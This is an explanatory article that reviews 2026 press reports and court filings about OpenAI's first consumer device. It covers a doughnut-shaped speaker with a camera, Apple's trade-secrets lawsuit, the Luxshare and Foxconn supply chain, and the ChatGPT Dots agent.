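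Two people with knowledge of the speaker said it would cost $200 to $300, close to the $299 price of Apple's HomePod. One of them said it would have a camera that could detect things such as objects on a nearby table. It would also pick up conversations around it. Both said owners could buy things by having the speaker recognise their faces, much as iPhone owners do with Face ID.

Face recognition would help a shared speaker identify who is making a purchase. A phone usually belongs to one person, but anyone in a kitchen can talk to a speaker, including a child or a guest. A system that uses an ordinary camera might accept a photograph of the owner. Face ID avoids this by projecting infrared dots to measure the face's depth, and similar hardware would add to the speaker's cost. The Information's sources compared only the feature to Face ID, not the hardware, so OpenAI may have had a simpler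 method in mind.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a $200 to $300 smart speaker* also described the device using its camera to observe its surroundings and make suggestions without being asked. It might, for example, tell its owner to go to bed early before an important meeting. To do this, the software would have to combine the video with the owner's calendar and judge whether the advice was welcome. The device would also be hard to sell to people who dislike having a camera and microphones running at home.

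The other devices were further from release. Mass production of the glasses was unlikely before 2028, according to Reuters' summary. OpenAI did not immediately comment to Reuters. The Decoder wrote that the lamp existed as prototypes with no clear launch date.

The date reported for the speaker, February 2027 at the earliest, is not separate confirmation of Welinder's. His filing had been public for eleven days, and The Decoder attributed the date to it. The reported date was also slightly less precise, because Welinder had ruled out nearly all of February. The report added the type of device. The Information had a track record that Smart Pikachu lacked. It had pointed to a speaker without a display as early as September 2025, and its January estimate of the release date had been close to Welinder's.

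A speaker would also fit everything OpenAI had told the court about its first product, since it isn't worn in or on the ear. However, OpenAI had never said publicly that it was making a speaker. The reported features were less certain than the product itself. The report of a camera, for instance, came from one person, and engineers could still remove the camera because the earliest sale was a year away.

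The lineup that opened The Information's report did not include earbuds, and neither did the summaries from Reuters and MacRumors (*Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera*, 2026). Only The Decoder listed an audio wearable called Sweetpea, along with a stylus called Gumdrop and a manufacturing role for Foxconn. It did not say whether these details came from The Information's sources or from the January leaks, which it had covered at the time. If they came from The Information's sources, people close to the project knew of a Sweetpea, and the codename would have its first support from outside the leak. If The Decoder added them as background, Smart Pikachu was still the only source for the codename. Either way, the speaker came first, which contradicts the January claim that OpenAI would begin with earbuds.

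## Speaker reports and the missed September date, April to December 2026

In July 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the project, reported that OpenAI's first device would be a smart speaker, as The Information had reported in February. The speaker would have no screen, and owners could move it around the home. Horne (2026) summarised the report for Android Authority on 14 July in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*. The speaker was meant to be a physical version of ChatGPT, and it might use cameras, other sensors and personal data to tailor its help and offer it unprompted. OpenAI planned to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027, although the timing could change.

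### A doughnut the size of a hockey puck

Bloomberg described a rechargeable, "humanlike" speaker, according to *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* (Moon, 2026). A battery would let the owner carry it between rooms. Away from the home's Wi-Fi, it would need a phone's connection or its own modem.

In early August Bloomberg reported that the device would look like a doughnut, have moving parts and cost more than $300, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Working on AI Smart Speaker* (2026) added that an owner could carry it around the house in one hand. Telecompaper's *OpenAI prepares 'donut' size AI speaker for launch in 2027* described it as a more advanced assistant than the previous generation of smart speakers.

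By November the rumoured price was $300 to $400, up from the $200 to $300 that The Information's sources had given in February. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported the higher figure in *供应链确认OpenAI首款AI硬件年底启动出货* ("Supply chain confirms OpenAI's first AI hardware will start shipping at year-end") and noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Motors and more expensive memory could both have raised the price.

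The same article described the device as about the size of a hockey puck, which is 7.6 centimetres wide and 2.5 centimetres thick. Amazon's early Echo Dot speakers were only slightly larger. A speaker that small can reproduce a voice clearly but has little room to move the air that low notes need, so people would probably buy it more for conversation than for music.

It is less clear what would move. One plausible use for a motor is to turn the camera towards whoever is talking. The device could work out the direction from the delay between its microphones. If two of them are 6 centimetres apart, sound from one side reaches the nearer one about 0.17 milliseconds before the other, which ordinary audio electronics can measure. Turning would also show people that the device had detected them. Without a screen, it would otherwise need a light or a sound to do this.

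Bloomberg's reports are stronger evidence for the speaker than Economic Daily's report was for the earbuds. Economic Daily had repeated the leaker's date and volume exactly. Bloomberg gave a different price from The Information's and added details about the device's shape and moving parts, so its reporters evidently had their own information. Bloomberg and The Information might still have shared a source inside the company.

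### The speaker and Sweetpea compared

The table compares Smart Pikachu's original claims with what Bloomberg and the Chinese press later reported about the speaker.

| | Sweetpea, January 2026 | Speaker, July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where people would use it | Behind the ears, at home or outside | Around the house |
| Sensors | Muscle-signal and ultrasound sensors, going by the labels on a diagram | Microphones, a camera and sensors for the surroundings |
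| Price | None given; parts said to cost almost as much as a phone's | More than $300, perhaps up to $400 |
| Maker | Foxconn | Luxshare |
| Date | Release near September 2026 | Factory shipments from the end of 2026, release in 2027 |

A speaker also avoids most of the power problem that made the leaked earpiece implausible. A speaker the size of a hockey puck would have a surface of about 150 square centimetres, fifteen times the area assumed earlier for an earpiece. By the same rule of thumb, it would give off about 1.5 watts of heat when 10 °C warmer than the air. Nobody wears a speaker, so it could run hotter. At 25 °C above the air, it would give off almost 4 watts, the full load of the phone-class chip in the earlier example, though it would feel hot in the hand.

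The speaker's battery could be larger too. A 10 watt-hour battery, smaller than a typical phone's, could run the same chip for two and a half hours, compared with three minutes in the earpiece. The owner could also leave the speaker on a charger. The powerful processor Smart Pikachu described would have been a reasonable choice for this kind of device.

### Apple's trade-secrets suit

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July, four days before the first Bloomberg report on the speaker. The other defendants were io, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan, and Chang Liu, an engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI in January. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) alleges that Liu downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files after leaving, and that Tan told job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews. According to Fortune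 (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI encouraged candidates to study confidential material beforehand.

Two of the allegations concern OpenAI's own hardware more directly. Apple claims that OpenAI misled one of Apple's partners into performing a secret metal-finishing process for it. Apple also claims that OpenAI used inside knowledge to question another supplier, whose work includes power and batteries, about confidential components. If both claims are true, OpenAI was experimenting with metal surfaces and looking for help with parts, which would fit a rechargeable speaker and the leaked metal pebble equally well.

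Apple's complaint gives little support to the earbud story. It names the iPhone, Apple Watch and MacBook as products Apple's secrets relate to. The 85 paragraphs that set out the facts do not mention earbuds, headphones or speakers. The closest reference is to "display, acoustic, and touch subsystems", all of which a phone has, in a list of component technologies.

Tan allegedly asked one candidate to bring parts the candidate had worked on at Apple: batteries, circuit boards, shields and systems-in-package, which combine several chips in one small module. Such modules are useful in earbuds and watches, where space is tight, but the request does not show what OpenAI was building because the parts came from the candidate's work at Apple.

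Apple also states that OpenAI announced a partnership with Foxconn in 2025 "for its own production" and engaged Luxshare and Goertek for components. The footnote cites OpenAI's announcement of the io merger and an online article from July 2025. The only Foxconn agreement OpenAI has announced came four months after that article and covered data-centre equipment. Although Apple knows all three suppliers well, it was apparently relying on press coverage for this point.

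OpenAI denies the allegations. *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), which OpenAI published on 3 August, says "we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets". OpenAI also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help with their work after he had left, and said that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. In an October filing, it described its products as "a new family of devices designed for the AI era", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article. The phrase confirms that OpenAI plans several products but does not identify any.

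Also on 3 August, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to bar OpenAI, Tan and Liu from using or disclosing its secrets while the case continued, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one. OpenAI voluntarily agreed there not to use the alleged secrets in the meantime, according to *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026). *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* (Keverenge, 2026) described the state of the case on 19 November without mentioning an injunction, so Davila had probably not issued one by then.

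The injunction Apple requested would not ban OpenAI from selling a speaker, but it could delay the product if its design depended on something Apple owns. For example, OpenAI might have to replace a metal finish and test the new one for scratches, colour and interference with radio signals. The trial is not due until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026), so OpenAI could begin selling the device several months before a jury hears the case.

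The lawsuit may eventually reveal more about the hardware, because Apple can ask again later for OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. On 13 October, Davila refused Apple's request for the research on an accelerated schedule, saying that such requests belonged in the ordinary exchange of evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).

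The next day OpenAI told the court that a former employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. It said the files included pictures, manufacturing data and supplier information for at least one unreleased device. Apple said it had found no evidence for this. Such files could confirm what OpenAI was building, but OpenAI has strong reason to ask the court to keep them sealed.

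### September passes without a device

OpenAI did not put a device on sale in September 2026. In mid-October Bloomberg still described the doughnut-shaped speaker as OpenAI's first consumer hardware product, which suggests that no earbuds had come out in September. On 19 November IT之家 noted that OpenAI had not officially announced the form of its first device. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman wrote on 6 December that the first device would arrive in 2027.

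OpenAI had not unveiled a device by early December either. The timeline Chris Lehane gave in Davos ran to the end of the month. He had hedged it, so an unveiling in early 2027 would be late but would not break a firm promise.

OpenAI never announced the September date, so it did not miss a deadline of its own. In February, the leaker had revised the forecast to simple audio-only earbuds in 2026. That forecast still had a few weeks left in December, but in a court filing of 9 February, OpenAI had ruled out any sale before the end of February 2027.

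The timing makes it hard to believe that the leaker described a real plan that OpenAI later changed. Smart Pikachu posted the September date on 12 January, four weeks before OpenAI's filing. Within those four weeks, OpenAI would have had to postpone its first sale, then eight months away, by at least five months. The Information had also reported on 1 January that the first device was about a year away. A September target might have existed in 2025 and remained in an old document, but it was probably out of date by the time the leaker published it.

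### Luxshare and the shipments at the end of 2026

The November report that IT之家 relayed came from the mainland newspaper National Business Daily. Its supply-chain sources said shipments of OpenAI's first device would begin at the end of 2026. They said Luxshare would be the sole assembler and also supply core components, and that other Chinese companies would take part in the project.

In January, Economic Daily expected Foxconn to get the order, and Smart Pikachu said Foxconn was preparing to build Sweetpea. The November account is more convincing. It fits both The Information's 2025 report of an assembly contract and the August 2026 remark by Luxshare's chief operating officer about an unnamed foreign AI customer. Supply chain sources are also more likely to know the assembler a month before shipments than a year before, because by then parts makers need to know where to deliver.

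Shipments in December 2026 would not contradict what OpenAI told the court, because OpenAI was describing when it would ship to customers. For Luxshare, the customer is OpenAI, and a shipment happens when finished devices leave the factory. The devices must then travel abroad, clear customs and reach warehouses and shops. OpenAI would also want to build up stock before accepting orders, since a new product often sells fastest in its first days.

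The dates could fit together, because a gap of about two months between first shipment and first sale would be normal for a product that has to be available in many places on the same day. To use invented figures, suppose Luxshare begins shipping 50,000 devices a week on 28 December and OpenAI starts sales nine weeks later, on 1 March. Luxshare would have shipped 450,000 devices by then, but if shipping by sea and customs took five weeks, only the 200,000 from the first four weeks would arrive in time. OpenAI would have to send the others by air or sell them later.

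"Shipment" can also refer to an earlier stage. A microphone maker ships when it delivers parts to Luxshare, perhaps weeks before anyone assembles a complete device. A factory may also ship small batches for testing. National Business Daily's sources could have meant any of these, so the report does not establish that OpenAI would have a large stock of speakers by the new year, let alone that people could buy one for Christmas.

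Foxconn may assemble a different OpenAI product, a smartphone. Reports that OpenAI was developing the phone appeared in April 2026, and in November the Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported that Foxconn's subsidiary FIH Mobile had won the order to assemble it. Keverenge also cited a report from Cailian Press, another Chinese outlet, that the phone could go on sale in late 2027 or 2028. Luxshare would reportedly supply components, although the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had earlier named it as the phone's exclusive manufacturer. Kuo also expected a custom 2-nanometre MediaTek processor and shipments of up to 30 million phones across 2027 and 2028, well below the 40 to 50 million earbuds that Smart Pikachu had forecast for a single year. Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed the order. If the reports are right, Smart Pikachu's claim that Foxconn was preparing for several OpenAI devices may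 have been partly true, even though Foxconn was not making the first one.

### A speaker built around ChatGPT Dots

Gurman's 6 December report was mainly about the device's software. According to IT之家's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026) ("OpenAI's first AI hardware revealed"), OpenAI would build its first device around ChatGPT Dots. The hardware description had changed little since August. The device would be shaped like a doughnut, about the size of a hockey puck, and similar to a smart speaker. It might have animated effects and even moving parts.

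Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın geliştirdiği yeni cihaz, yapay zeka ajanı Dots'u merkeze alabilir* (2026) ("OpenAI's new device may centre on the AI agent Dots") describes Dots as OpenAI's personal AI agent. An agent is software that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. IT之家 described Dots as a layer of personality on top of Computer Use, the feature that lets ChatGPT operate other software. A model with this ability typically processes an image of the screen, outputs a click or text to type, then uses a new image to check whether the step worked.

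With the user's permission, Dots can read their email and calendar and learn details of their life. It can also shop for them if they let another OpenAI product, ChatGPT Wallet, manage their money.

For example, someone cooking dinner might ask a speaker to move a dental appointment to the following week. The voice model would confirm the request and pass it to Dots, which would find the dentist's email, check the calendar for free afternoons and open the practice's booking page. The speaker would then read out two possible times. Once the person chose one, Dots would complete the form and update the calendar. The speaker would only have to listen, talk and stay online, because the rest can happen in a data centre.

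Smart Pikachu had described a much more awkward arrangement for Sweetpea, in which the earpiece would operate an iPhone by giving commands to Siri. Dots could reach many of the same services through the user's online accounts, without Siri or a nearby iPhone. It would still have trouble with anything that exists only on the phone, such as Apple's Messages, which has no website where an agent could log in.

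Giving a shared speaker access to email and money makes it more important to identify who is talking. A child could order something, or a guest could ask about the owner's appointments. The face recognition that The Information described in February would help if the person was in front of the camera. Owners might also want Dots to require confirmation on their phone before spending more than a small amount.

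OpenAI could offer the same agent through a phone, glasses or earbuds instead of a doughnut-shaped speaker, as long as the device had a microphone and a connection. The choice of Dots therefore shows what OpenAI wants its first device to do, but leaves the form of its later devices open.

### The earbuds at the end of 2026

By December the earbuds had largely disappeared from reporting on OpenAI's plans. Neither IT之家's account of Gurman's report nor Keverenge's article on the phone mentions them. The Decoder's February article comes closest to a credible report that still includes them. It listed Sweetpea alongside the speaker without making clear where the name came from. Headphonesty was still writing about the earbuds in May, but relied on the leaked details.

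This silence is weaker evidence than the missed September date. Reporters writing about a company's first device need not list everything else it is considering, and the press did not report on the phone until April, though OpenAI had presumably been working on it for some time. OpenAI has also kept referring to a family of devices, which could come to include earbuds, but they would be its second product at the earliest. The later products with reported dates are the phone, in late 2027 or 2028, and the smart glasses, which The Information's sources did not expect to reach mass production before 2028.
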